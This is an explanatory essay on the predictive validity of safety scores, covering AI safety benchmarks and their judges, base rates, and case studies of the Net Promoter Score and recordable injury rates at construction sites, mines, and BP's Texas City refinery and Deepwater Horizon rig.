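# Safety scores as industry standards: why weakly validated ones spread, and how to test whether they predict harm

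## What a safety score claims and how such a claim is tested

A safety score is a number, grade or rank intended to show how safe a product, a firm or an AI model is. Car makers advertise crash-test stars, builders report injury rates to their clients, and software teams rank flaws by a severity number. AI developers publish results on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts or tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. Buyers rely on such scores because they cannot crash a car before buying it or read a chatbot's future conversations before licensing it. Both buyers and regulators who write a score into a rule want to know whether the system with the better score will cause less harm.

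Article 51 of the EU AI Act is such a rule. It lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which AI models pose a systemic risk. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measurement to Meaning* that this classification may become meaningless if the benchmarks do not capture the risk.

Psychologists had already met this problem by the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association set out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained the committee's main innovation, and people who evaluate AI now borrow much of its vocabulary.

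### The terms

A construct is the attribute that a test's designers want to measure, such as a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Constructs can't be observed directly. A mood questionnaire, for example, only picks up signs of cheerfulness. Reliability is how far a score stays the same when the test, the judge or the sample varies but the thing being measured does not. A bathroom scale is reliable if it shows the same weight when you step off and back on. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct and not something else. An arithmetic exam written in difficult English has lower construct validity because some pupils will fail because their English is weak.

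A criterion is the real-world outcome against which researchers check a score, and criterion validity is how strongly the score is related to that outcome. A home pregnancy test has criterion validity if the women who test positive are pregnant. Criterion validity is called predictive validity when the score comes before the outcome.

Driver licensing in Queensland, Australia, is an example of predictive validity. In 2008 the state began to require a video test of how well new drivers perceive hazards. *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, by Horswill, Hill and Wetton, found that drivers who failed were 25% more likely to crash while driving in the following year, after adjusting for age, sex and how much they drove. The uncertainty is wide, from 6% to 48%. The true difference may be larger, because candidates who fail must go another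 year without carrying friends or driving after dark, which may reduce their crashes. The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV describes these restrictions in *How useful is hazard perception as part of driver training and driving test?* A 25% difference can't identify which drivers will crash, but it is the right kind of evidence for predictive validity because the researchers had the scores before they counted the crashes.

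### Consistent scores and sensible-looking tests

Reliability is fairly easy to show, since it takes only repeated testing, but it isn't enough to justify a buyer's reliance on a score. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence on lie detectors, mainly for screening government employees. It concluded that a highly reliable test has little use if it measures something other than its target. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses, from which an examiner infers whether someone is lying. But a truthful person who fears being disbelieved can show the same responses, so two examiners might agree on every chart and both mistake anxiety for lying.

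AI benchmarks can go wrong in the same way. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested 13 models on five safety benchmarks and swapped the automated judges that decide whether an answer is unsafe. One benchmark's judge marked about 97% of answers unsafe, and nearly as high a share on the other benchmarks' prompts. Its ratings were consistent but almost useless for telling models apart. When the other four judges scored the same answers, the unsafe share fell to between 12% and 45%, depending on the judge. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five benchmark developers, who said it is also hard to get human raters to agree on safety constructs.

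Suppose a developer gets the judges to agree, removes the bad questions, and shows the test to a panel of experts, who find it sensible. Psychologists say that a test that looks sensible has face validity, but this is not evidence that its score predicts anything. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of commonsense tests for AI, similarly notes that improving a dataset's annotation does not by itself establish criterion validity.

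Some medical treatments have improved a marker of risk and still harmed patients. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign, so doctors reasonably expected drugs that suppress them to save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of 1989, the drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than those who did not. The review *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* treats the trial as the classic case of researchers being misled by a surrogate, a marker that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Similarly, fluoride treatment for osteoporosis made bones denser while the number of fractures went up, according to *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*. The reasoning behind both treatments was plausible, and only a count of deaths or fractures could show that it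 was wrong. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* reports that trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overestimate the benefit of treatments by more than 40%.

A measure can also work well without looking like what it measures. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a rising column of mercury does not look like hotness, yet the thermometer measures it far better than the human hand. They also mention an employer who gives a test with blocks and cares only whether the score predicts good work, not whether applicants can manipulate blocks. Expert review is useful because experts can notice that a test leaves out something important, but it can't replace checking scores against outcomes.

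A buyer only needs better-scoring systems to cause less harm, but a regulator who rewards high scores also needs harm to fall when firms raise their scores. The heart drugs illustrate the difference, because irregular beats may predict death well even if treating them does not prevent it.

### The evidence depends on the claim

A score can therefore be valid only for a particular claim. Salaudeen and colleagues build their framework on this point, requiring stronger evidence the wider the gap between what the test measured and what is being claimed. To apply this rule, one first asks whether the claim is about something directly measurable or about a construct. One then asks whether the test measured that same thing. If it measured something else, one also asks whether the step from the measurement to the claim is direct or depends on a construct in between.

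The main example Salaudeen and colleagues use is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If a developer claims only that a model can answer questions of this kind, the score measures nearly what is claimed, and the main concerns are whether the questions cover the subject and whether the result holds in other settings. If the claim is that the model can answer scientific questions in general, someone must show that GPQA scores predict this broader ability, and they found no evidence of predictive validity in the paper that introduced the test. A claim about general reasoning ability is even harder to support because it needs construct validity, including some proof that the test measures reasoning and not memorized facts.

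The same steps work for safety. If a chatbot refuses 95% of the harmful requests in a benchmark, a sales brochure could print any of three claims beside that score. The first is that the chatbot refuses most requests like those in the benchmark. This is a modest claim, and the benchmark may be nearly enough to support it. The second is that it will refuse more of the customers' harmful requests than the rival product, which requires a comparison with real use. The third is that fewer people will get hurt if customers choose it, which requires data on people getting hurt.

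Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the logic into a formula:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

The measured scores *M(F)* of a set of models *F* support an inference *I* only when combined with additional assumptions *A*. Anyone who draws the inference therefore has to state those assumptions, look for evidence for and against them, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that a result can support several limited conclusions individually without supporting a chain of reasoning that combines them, because the conclusions may apply to different cases or conditions.

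Some theorists reject this claim-centered approach and hold that validity is a property of the test itself, which is valid if the attribute really causes the scores. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional associations, takes the claim-centered view, and that seems right for safety scores. Queensland's hazard test could predict crashes among new drivers but not among people with thirty years of driving experience. A more practical complaint is that the framework does not say how much evidence is enough. Salaudeen and colleagues admit that their ratings of the GPQA claims are subjective, and they advise deciding how much evidence to require by how bad the harm could be, though two honest people could still disagree on the amount.

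### Base rates and the value of a warning

A safety score that predicts harm may be of little or great use, depending on how common the harm is. Suppose 100 AI systems are deployed and 5 later have a serious incident, meaning one in which a system in real use caused or nearly caused harm. A safety score had flagged 20 of the 100 as risky, including 4 of those 5.

| | Serious incident later | No serious incident | Total |
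|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 79 | 80 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The developer of the score can truthfully say that it found 80% of the bad cases, while a critic can point out that 80% of its warnings were false. The score was also right about only 83 of the 100 systems, whereas a rule of never flagging anything would have been right about 95. The score is still useful to a buyer, because 1 in 5 of the flagged systems had an incident, compared with 1 in 80 of the rest.

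So many of the warnings are false because the base rate, the share of all systems that go on to have an incident, is only 5%. The same score would still flag 80% of the bad systems and about 17% of the harmless ones at any base rate. But if only 5 systems in 1,000 had an incident, about 98% of the warnings would be false, compared with about 17% of the warnings if half of all systems had one.

A correlation shows none of this. In the table, the correlation between flag and incident is 0.34, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It drops to 0.12 with 5 incidents per 1,000 systems and rises to 0.63 with incidents in half of all systems, though the score separates bad systems from harmless ones equally well each time. A correlation can also look weak just because a study compared systems with nearly equal scores. With only 5 incidents, one more miss would cut the share of incidents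 caught from 80% to 60%. The correlation also doesn't reflect the consequences of a mistake. If each flag means another week of testing, 16 unnecessary weeks may be acceptable for catching 4 serious incidents, but if a flag keeps a product off the market, the same score would block 16 harmless products.

The National Research Council's polygraph committee considered a hypothetical test, more accurate than any polygraph is likely to be, given to 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. If the test were set to catch 8 of the spies, 1,606 people would fail, 1,598 of them loyal. A stricter threshold for failing someone would cut the failures to 41, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass. For a somewhat less accurate test, the committee calculated that 81% of the people who failed would be lying if half of those tested were liars, but only 0.4% would be if 1 in 1,000 were. It concluded that the polygraph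 was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees, even though it beats guessing in criminal investigations. Doctors accept imperfect screening tests, usually because they can follow a positive result with a better test. A buyer should ask whether such a follow-up exists for a flagged AI system.

### Bad answers and actual harm

The meaning of "incident" in the table matters because people who discuss AI safety scores often treat three different outcomes as one. A chatbot may recommend a dangerous dose of a painkiller in reply to a test prompt, it may do so in reply to a real person, or that person may take the dose and end up in hospital.

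Whether a test result holds in real use depends on what people ask and how they ask it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the difference between testing and real use an evaluation gap and states that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behavior. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. Whether a bad answer leads to harm depends on other things, such as whether the person believes it and whether a pharmacist steps in.

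The number of incidents also depends on exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. Suppose one model gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and another in 1 of every 100. If the first has 10 million conversations and the second has 100,000, the first gives 10,000 dangerous answers and the second gives 1,000, even though the first has the lower rate. A buyer choosing between them should care about the rate, while a regulator counting casualties may care more about the total.

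The meaning of a "predictive validity" claim therefore depends on the criterion, which is the outcome the score is supposed to predict. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines the term for AI as predicting performance in real deployment, which is not the same as predicting harm. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* examines whether commonsense scores predict results on other, more realistic tasks. Both are reasonable to study, but a regulator couldn't learn from either whether anyone got hurt. Harm data are also flawed, because incident records contain only what somebody noticed and reported. Cronbach and Meehl warned that a criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test.

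Four of the eight cases that follow come from outside AI: a customer-survey number, workplace injury rates, severity scores for software flaws, and crash-test stars. The other four are a safety grade for chatbots, a pair of benchmarks that measure refusals, a developer's forecasts of its own models' misbehavior, and a comparison of AI incidents with earlier test scores. Each case covers what the score is, who made it matter, what anyone has tested it against, and what they found.

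## Net Promoter Score: one survey question as a measure of growth

The Net Promoter Score (NPS) measures customer loyalty, not safety, but it is a well-studied example of a score that became a standard before anyone had shown that it predicts the outcome it is meant to predict, in this case a company's revenue growth. Researchers can look up that growth in the company's accounts.

A company that uses NPS asks its customers how likely they are, on a scale from 0 to 10, to recommend it to a friend or colleague. Customers who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, those who answer 7 or 8 are passives, and those who answer 0 to 6 are detractors. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors:

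$$\text{NPS} = 100 \times \frac{\text{promoters} - \text{detractors}}{\text{all respondents}}$$

It can range from −100, if every customer is a detractor, to 100.

An airline with 40% promoters and 25% detractors scores 15. A bank with 15% promoters and no detractors also scores 15, although only the airline has detractors to win back. A customer's answer can also rise from 0 to 6 without changing the score, while a rise from 6 to 7 adds as much as a rise from 8 to 9. If each company surveys 400 people, the margin of error is about 8 points for the airline's score and 3.5 for the bank's.

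People answer the question fairly consistently. Sauro and Lewis, in *A Report Card for the Net Promoter Score*, surveyed 259 people twice, 17 to 47 days apart, and found a correlation of 0.75 between the two sets of answers. Both write for MeasuringU, a research firm that has defended the score against many critics.

### Reichheld's claim and its evidence

Fred Reichheld, a consultant at Bain & Company, introduced the score in 2003 in the Harvard Business Review article *One Number You Need to Grow*. Customer surveys at the time could run to 100 questions, and Reichheld wanted something simple enough for a chief executive to follow. After two years of testing questions, he claimed that willingness to recommend a company was usually the best predictor of its revenue growth. By his account, in 11 of 14 industries it ranked first or second among the measures he tried.

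Reichheld compared Net Promoter Scores from 2001 and 2002 with growth between 1999 and 2002, so much of the growth came before the survey. This correlation can't establish that the score predicts growth, because the growth may explain the score. A company whose new product sells well will probably have more enthusiastic customers by the time someone surveys them.

Outsiders could not check the analysis either. Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Net Promoter Score (NPS) Fails to Predict Revenue Growth* that Reichheld claimed to have investigated more than 400 companies but seems to have analyzed about 50, and that the published charts show only 14. They also suspect that he chose the cutoffs for promoters and detractors because they fitted growth best in his own data, so they might not fit other data. Reichheld explained the cutoffs by saying that customers fell into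 the three groups when he looked at how often they bought again and referred friends.

Bain later made stronger claims. In *The Microeconomics of Customer Relationships* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2006), Reichheld reported that a 12-point increase in NPS corresponds, on average, to a doubling of a company's growth rate. Bain & Company's *How the Net Promoter Score Relates to Growth* states that the score explains roughly 20% to 60% of the variation in growth among competitors in most industries. Bain concedes that a high score guarantees nothing. HomeBanc had the highest NPS of any American mortgage bank but went bankrupt in the 2007 mortgage crisis.

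### How widely companies adopted it

In *The Dubious Argument Against NPS* (Bain & Company, 2019), Reichheld wrote that more than 60% of the Fortune 1000, the thousand largest US companies by revenue, used the recommendation question as their main customer metric. Colvin put the share using NPS at two-thirds or more in *The simple metric that's taking over big business* (2020). Reichheld and colleagues repeated the two-thirds figure in *Net Promoter 3.0* (Harvard Business Review, November 2021).

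These numbers are less reliable than they look. Two of the three come from the score's inventor, and Colvin admits that no one knows how many companies use it, since anyone can send the survey without telling Bain. Madsen (2024), in *One marketing metric to rule them all?*, warns that much of the evidence on adoption is anecdotal, and cites a 2010 survey in which about a quarter of respondents had never heard of the metric and only 19% found it very useful. There is firmer evidence that large companies talk about the score. The *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 150 mentions in the 2018 earnings calls of 50 S&P 500 companies. None of those companies ever reported a decline in its score, according to Fintech Nexus' *Observations from the Fintech Snark Tank*.

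### Is it the best predictor?

Reichheld claimed both that NPS predicts growth and that nothing else predicts it better. A score could easily predict growth without being the best predictor of it.

Keiningham, Cooil and colleagues (2007) tested whether NPS is a superior measure of growth in *A longitudinal examination of net promoter and firm revenue growth*. They used data from 21 firms and more than 15,500 interviews in a national customer survey in Norway, and also compared Reichheld's published results with the American Customer Satisfaction Index, a long-running survey of customer satisfaction. They studied industries that Reichheld had used as examples, but could not reproduce the "clear superiority" he had described.

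MeasuringU reexamined the Norwegian analysis and objected that it had only three to five firms in each industry. The correlations between NPS and revenue growth ran from −0.45 for petrol stations to 0.86 for security systems. With four firms, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so even 0.86 could be luck. The Norwegian interviewers also used a 10-point scale instead of Reichheld's 11-point scale. These are good reasons not to call NPS useless based on this study, but they don't show that it beats its rivals. Reichheld's own charts also have too few companies per industry.

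Larger comparisons have not shown that NPS is consistently better than customer satisfaction at predicting growth. Sauro and Lewis compared the two scores for 71 companies in 12 industries. NPS had the higher correlation with growth in seven industries and satisfaction in the other five, which is about what one would expect, since the two measures have a correlation of 0.83 with each other. Sauro and Lewis gave the claim that NPS is consistently better a D. *Taking the measure of net promoter score* (Jaramillo, Deitz and colleagues, 2024), a University of Memphis study, found that both measures predict differences in financial performance when examined separately, and that satisfaction explains slightly more. It also found that the recommendation question works the same way across demographic groups, and that the scores match people's reports of word of mouth in most product categories.

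Even work by people who like the score does not support the claim in Reichheld's title. A company would gain little by switching from tracking satisfaction to NPS, or back.

### Does it predict growth at all?

The best evidence that NPS predicts growth comes from Sauro and Lewis, who compared scores with growth in the years that followed and graded the claim C+. In seven of Reichheld's industries, NPS explained 38% of the variation in growth over the next two years. They then collected data on 158 companies in 14 other industries, where it explained only 12% over two years, a correlation of 0.35, and 10% over four. The drop suggests that Reichheld's examples were unusually favorable. If scores and growth both follow roughly bell-shaped curves, a correlation of 0.35 means that the company with the higher score grows faster in about 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

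Lundmark and colleagues found that NPS did not reliably predict any of six measures of company growth, including Reichheld's, after they adjusted for industry and year. They used five surveys of American adults between 2006 and 2015, which gave them 53 observations of 30 companies. NPS came closest with growth that began two years before the survey, which hardly counts as prediction. Moving the cutoffs and rewording the question did not help, and neither satisfaction nor liking for the company did any better. The only promising measure was how often customers said they had actually recommended the company, which was weakly related to three of the six growth measures.

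That study was small, and three of its five surveys took place in 2008 and 2009, during a severe recession. Its estimate of the link between NPS and growth in the year after the survey was slightly negative but very uncertain. A 20-point lead in NPS could go with anything from about 7 percentage points less growth to 4 points more, so the study could easily have missed a link as modest as the one Sauro and Lewis report. Lundmark and colleagues reply that Reichheld seems to have used a sample of about the same size, and that a sample that size should be enough to detect a link between growth and the "ultimate" customer metric. This is a fair answer to Reichheld, but it doesn't rule out the weaker claim that NPS is somewhat informative.

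Researchers followed seven of the biggest US sportswear brands from 2013 to 2017, using 193,220 ratings from buyers aged 16 to 30. They calculated NPS both among each brand's own customers, as companies first used it, and among all sportswear buyers. When a brand's score among all buyers rose by one point, its sales growth in the next quarter was about 1.5 percentage points higher, but the effect was gone after two quarters. Brands with high scores did not grow faster than brands with low scores, and the score among a brand's own customers did not predict growth at all. Adding NPS raised the share of variation the researchers' model explained from 32% to only 35%, and a question about whether people would consider buying the brand did equally well.

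This may not hold outside sportswear. When Lundmark and colleagues added non-customers to their own data, the predictions did not improve. A popular new shoe could also raise both a brand's score and its sales, so even the sportswear result does not show that a company will grow if it works on its score.

Individual customers are easier to predict than companies. In Sauro and Lewis's *Does the Net Promoter Score Predict Recommendations?*, 320 users of online grocery services rated their service and reported back one to two months later. At follow-up, 58% of promoters said they had recommended the service in the past month, compared with 14% of detractors, and promoters reported spending 57% more than detractors. These figures are self-reported, and promoters may exaggerate. Keiningham, who also co-wrote a 2015 study of 80,000 customers, told the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by MeasuringU,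 that changes in people's scores have almost no relationship to how they divide their money between brands. Both findings can be true, since promoters may spend more than detractors even if customers don't spend more when their own scores rise.

NPS probably helps predict future growth only a little, and how much it helps varies by industry. This is a far weaker claim than the one that made the score famous.

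### Why the criticism did not stop its use

Some of the reasons for NPS's popularity are practical. Colvin reports that managers like a single number they can explain without charts, and that Bain let anyone use the method for free. Many firms still make money from it. Bain handled nearly 750 projects to introduce NPS in the decade before 2020, and in 2019 the software company SAP paid $8 billion for Qualtrics, a customer-research firm most of whose clients use the score.

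Some companies with reason to oppose NPS also began using it. Gallup, the polling company, saw NPS as a threat to its consulting business and in 2006 called it "a popular idea that's dead wrong." By 2020 it was regularly using its clients' NPS data. J.D. Power, a customer-research firm that had seen NPS as a possible competitor, was measuring it for clients too.

Madsen adds that the Harvard name gave the idea prestige and that the business press was enthusiastic in the early years. Academic criticism may not have reached many managers. In an earlier study, Madsen interviewed managers who used the balanced scorecard, another popular management tool, and none had heard of a critique that was well known among academics. This evidence is only suggestive because it concerns a different tool.

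Another reason companies keep the survey, by their own account, is that they don't much care about the number. Executives at major companies unanimously told Colvin that the value lies in the follow-up question, which asks customers why they gave their score. Scotiabank, a Canadian bank, made more than a million calls to customers about their feedback between late 2016 and 2020. A company that uses the survey to find and fix complaints has no reason to drop it just because customer satisfaction predicts growth equally well.

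This is a good defense of the survey, but many companies do use the number in press releases and to set staff pay. Colvin describes car salesmen who say their children will go hungry unless the buyer gives them a 10, and shop workers at a telecom provider who replaced customers' phone numbers with their own so they could rate themselves. Honest scores can mislead too. Reichheld told Colvin that a company can gain 30 to 40 points by sending the survey under its own name instead of through a neutral research firm, which is more than the gap between the average and the best company in many industries.

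Reichheld blames misuse of the score rather than the score itself. In his reply to the *Wall Street Journal*, published by Bain & Company, he wrote that companies that make the score their goal invite manipulation, and that frontline staff's pay should almost never depend on it. Two years later, he and his colleagues introduced a companion measure, earned growth, which a company calculates from its accounts instead of a survey.

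## Recordable injury rates in workplace safety

The total recordable incident rate (TRIR) has been the main measure of workplace safety in the United States for about fifty years. Unlike NPS, it counts actual harm, so its connection to injuries needs no proof. But companies usually also use it to choose contractors and to judge whether a plant is under control, which works only if past injuries predict future injuries or deaths.

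The formula is short:

$$\text{TRIR} = \frac{\text{recordable injuries and illnesses} \times 200{,}000}{\text{hours worked}}$$

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) explains that the factor of 200,000 is the number of hours 100 employees work in a year, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. So a TRIR of 2 means about two cases a year for every 100 full-time workers. A work-related injury or illness is recordable if it leads to medical treatment beyond first aid, loss of consciousness, days away from work, restricted work, a transfer to another job, or death. Every recordable case counts equally, so a cut that needs stitches raises the rate as much as a death does. The rate excludes near misses, such as a falling beam that just misses someone.

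### From record-keeping to contracts and bonuses

The record-keeping rules under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave American employers a standard definition of a recordable injury, which let companies compare total recordable incident rates (TRIR) across firms and even industries. According to *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021), clients use TRIR to screen contractors and companies use it to evaluate managers. Executives also worry about it because it can affect insurance premiums and put off investors. Hallowell and colleagues had used TRIR as the outcome measure in their own earlier research, and they write that nobody had validated the assumptions behind these uses.

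An older theory also made the rate look like a measure of the risk of death. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, studied about 50,000 incidents and concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many also came to believe that minor and major injuries have the same causes, and that preventing cut fingers would therefore prevent deaths. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, note that Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so no one can check the ratio.

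### What three injuries can show

Suppose a company has three recordable injuries in 350,000 hours, about a year's work for 175 people. Its TRIR is 3 × 200,000 / 350,000, or 1.71. The company could have one injury or six the next year even if people worked just as safely, so we need to estimate which long-run rates could have produced the three injuries.

If every hour carries the same small risk and injuries happen independently, the number of injuries follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly *N* injuries when the long-run average is λ is

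$$P(N) = \frac{\lambda^N e^{-\lambda}}{N!}$$

The 95% interval for the company's true rate runs from 0.35 to 5.0 injuries per 200,000 hours, so the true rate could be a fifth of the reported figure or nearly three times as high. At the lower end, the company would average 0.62 injuries per 350,000 hours and have three or more 2.5% of the time. At the upper end, it would average 8.77 and have three or fewer 2.5% of the time. The uncertainty is probably greater than this interval suggests, because injuries sometimes come in clusters, as when a scaffold collapses under several people.

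Hallowell and colleagues calculated how the interval around a TRIR of 1.0 narrows as hours accumulate. They used a slightly different approximation.

| Hours worked | Full-time workers for one year | 95% interval around a TRIR of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 100 | 0.18 to 5.66 |
| 1 million | 500 | 0.43 to 2.34 |
| 10 million | 5,000 | 0.76 to 1.32 |
| 50 million | 25,000 | 0.88 to 1.13 |

Companies often report the rate to two decimal places. Justifying even one decimal place for a rate of 1.0, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.05, would take about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 people working for a year.

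This makes comparisons between firms less reliable. Suppose two contractors each have 100 workers, one with a true rate of 1 and the other with a true rate of 2. A client who compares their reported injuries for a single year has about an 18% chance of seeing fewer at the more dangerous contractor and a 21% chance of seeing a tie. Most real differences between firms are probably less than twofold.

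Larger firms have the same problem. Hallowell and colleagues compare a company that had 7 injuries in 980,000 hours with one that had 24 in 6 million, which gives rates of 1.4 and 0.8 per 200,000 hours. If both companies were equally safe, the smaller one would still look at least this much worse by chance about 13% of the time. One year's figures are enough to tell firms apart only if the firms are very large or their rates are very different.

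### The construction study

The Construction Safety Research Alliance, a partnership between industry and the University of Colorado Boulder, went beyond this arithmetic by testing the rate on company records. Ten construction companies gave Hallowell and colleagues monthly counts of recordable injuries, deaths and hours worked. These records cover 17 years according to the list of key findings at the front of the original 2020 report, but 15 according to its main text.

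The stated total of 3.26 trillion worker-hours is almost certainly a mistake, because it would require about 100 million people working full time at ten companies. A total of 3.26 billion hours, which would require about 100,000 workers, would be believable.

For each company, the researchers fitted several statistical models to its injury rates and kept the best one. They tested it repeatedly on data held back from the fitting, and used simulations to estimate how much of the result was due to chance. The best model predicted the observed TRIR in only 2% to 4% of trials, so they describe TRIR as 96% to 98% random. A company needed at least 100 months of data before its past rate predicted its future rate reasonably well. Over more than eight years, its managers and the work it does may change. The researchers also found no discernible association between TRIR and deaths.

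Safety managers had suspected much of this. One told the trade magazine ENR that the research was "tremendously validating" (*Civil Engineering Professor Challenges Conventional Wisdom on Measuring Jobsite Safety*).

The figure of 96% to 98% doesn't show that companies are all equally safe, or that a long record contains no information. Even someone who knew a company's risk exactly would fail to predict many individual results. If a company averages one injury a month, the best possible guess at next month's count is right only 37% of the time.

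The finding on deaths is harder to judge because the article gives neither the number of deaths nor the size of the association it tested. It refers readers to co-author Salas's doctoral dissertation for the details of the analysis. Deaths are also rare enough that a study of ten companies could miss a real link.

### Evidence from mines

American mines allow a better test because regulators keep injury, death and employment records for each one. Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 and checked whether a mine's injuries in one year predicted a fatal accident in the next. Their data included 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year.

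Mines that went on to have a death had higher injury rates beforehand. The three kinds of nonfatal injury in the study add up to about 5.1 per 200,000 hours at those mines, compared with 2.6 at the others. This is the most direct evidence that a measure like TRIR can predict deaths. But the sample ranges from coal mines to gravel pits, so some of the gap may reflect the kind of mine.

The study's main models used the number of injuries instead of the rate. Each additional injury that needed medical treatment but no days off work was associated with 19% higher odds of a fatal accident the next year. But large mines have more injuries and more deaths because more people work there. When Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked and other types of incident, the increase fell to 1%, which they could not distinguish from zero. Injuries that led to days off work also stopped predicting deaths.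 Permanently disabling injuries and near misses still predicted them, with odds 37% higher for each disabling injury and 2% higher for each near miss.

Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading*, found somewhat different results in data on 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017. They adjusted for hours worked but tested each type of incident separately. Each extra injury without lost days was associated with 4% higher odds of a fatal accident, while permanently disabling injuries no longer had a clear effect. The two studies share seven years of data, so the disagreement suggests that the results depend a good deal on the model. The effect is also small in absolute terms. A fatal accident happened in roughly 1 of every 400 mine-years, so one more injury without lost days would raise a mine's yearly risk from about 0.25% to 0.26%.

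Total working days lost predicted fatal accidents better than the number of injuries did. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) report in *Heinrich Revisited* that, after adjusting for hours worked, mines with more than 100 lost or restricted days in a year had about 2.7 times the odds of a fatal accident the next year as mines with none.

They also list what caused each type of incident. Handling materials accounted for 35% of the injuries without lost days but was not among the ten leading causes of death. Powered haulage, which includes trucks and conveyors, caused 29% of deaths but only 6% of those injuries. A mine could therefore greatly improve its rate by teaching people to lift properly and use hand tools safely, without making its trucks any less dangerous.

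The general claim of "no association" is therefore too strong, at least for mining. An injury record contains some information about the risk of death, and serious injuries seem to be more informative than minor ones. This is little help to a client comparing two small contractors, since both may have gone years without a serious injury.

### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

Injury rates have a further problem at refineries and drilling rigs, where people can be killed in two very different ways. Personal-injury risk is the chance that someone will slip, fall or get hit by a dropped tool. Such accidents are common and usually hurt one person. Process risk is the chance that the plant itself will release dangerous material or energy, as when a tank overflows and the vapor explodes. These accidents are rare but can kill many people at once. Preventing them takes sound pipes, working alarms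 and operators who know how to respond, not handrails and hard hats. Pipes, alarms and operators' skills can all get worse for years without causing a recordable injury.

BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, was deteriorating while its injury rate improved. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, describes the decline in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" recordable injury rate to BP's chief executive for refining and marketing. But the number of times material escaped from its equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The refinery had also completed only a third of the actions that its process-safety investigations called for. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents," and workers thought managers were "too worried about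 seat belts."

On March 15, 2005, the refinery's business plan included a warning that the site would likely "kill someone in the next 12-18 months." Two days later, the refinery's head told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever." On March 23, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid poured out of a stack, and the resulting vapor cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

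According to the CSB, a BP vice president said that the company's leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because the personal injury rates had improved. BP had raised the site's bonuses despite three deaths there in 2004. *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, in the Oil & Gas Journal, quotes a CSB investigator as saying that federal inspectors concentrated on sites with high injury rates. The inspectors had done only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998.

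Five years later, BP was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig run by the contractor Transocean. On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst out of the well and exploded, killing 11 people. A team of executives was visiting the rig at the time, partly to celebrate its low recordable injury rate, according to the CSB's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016).

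BP's safety report on the Gulf of Mexico for 2009 showed no deaths and recordable injury rates below 1. The report had a line for overdue inspections and tests but gave no numbers. It did not track well kicks, unplanned flows of fluid into a well that can lead to a blowout, although several Transocean rigs working for BP had experienced them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) also reviewed the performance plans of BP staff connected to the well. The plans included goals for the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) but none for continually improving process safety. The vice president in charge of drilling had several goals for containing costs.

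The CSB lists several other sites that had serious accidents despite good injury records. A refinery in Anacortes, Washington, won a national safety award a few weeks before an explosion there killed seven workers in 2010. All these cases come from disaster investigations, which leave out the many sites that had low injury rates and no disaster, so they can't show that a low rate makes a disaster more likely. They do show that a low rate is a poor reason not to intervene at a plant, which is how BP's leaders used it at Texas City.

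A low rate may not mean few injuries, because some may go unrecorded. The Texas City business plan warned that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences." BCSP's *Does OSHA's Injury Tracking Application Data Provide Reliable Representation* also warns that pressure to lower TRIR may lead safety staff to reclassify injuries as non-recordable, and that workers may hide injuries for fear of losing a job or a raise.

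### Proposed replacements

For process risk, the CSB wants companies to track warning signs such as leaks, overdue inspections and the time a crew takes to respond to a well kick. Tracking these would help only if managers acted on them, since BP was already counting leaks at Texas City. Managers there also tracked how promptly the refinery completed its process-safety actions, but BP dropped that measure from the bonus formula in 2003. The completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004.

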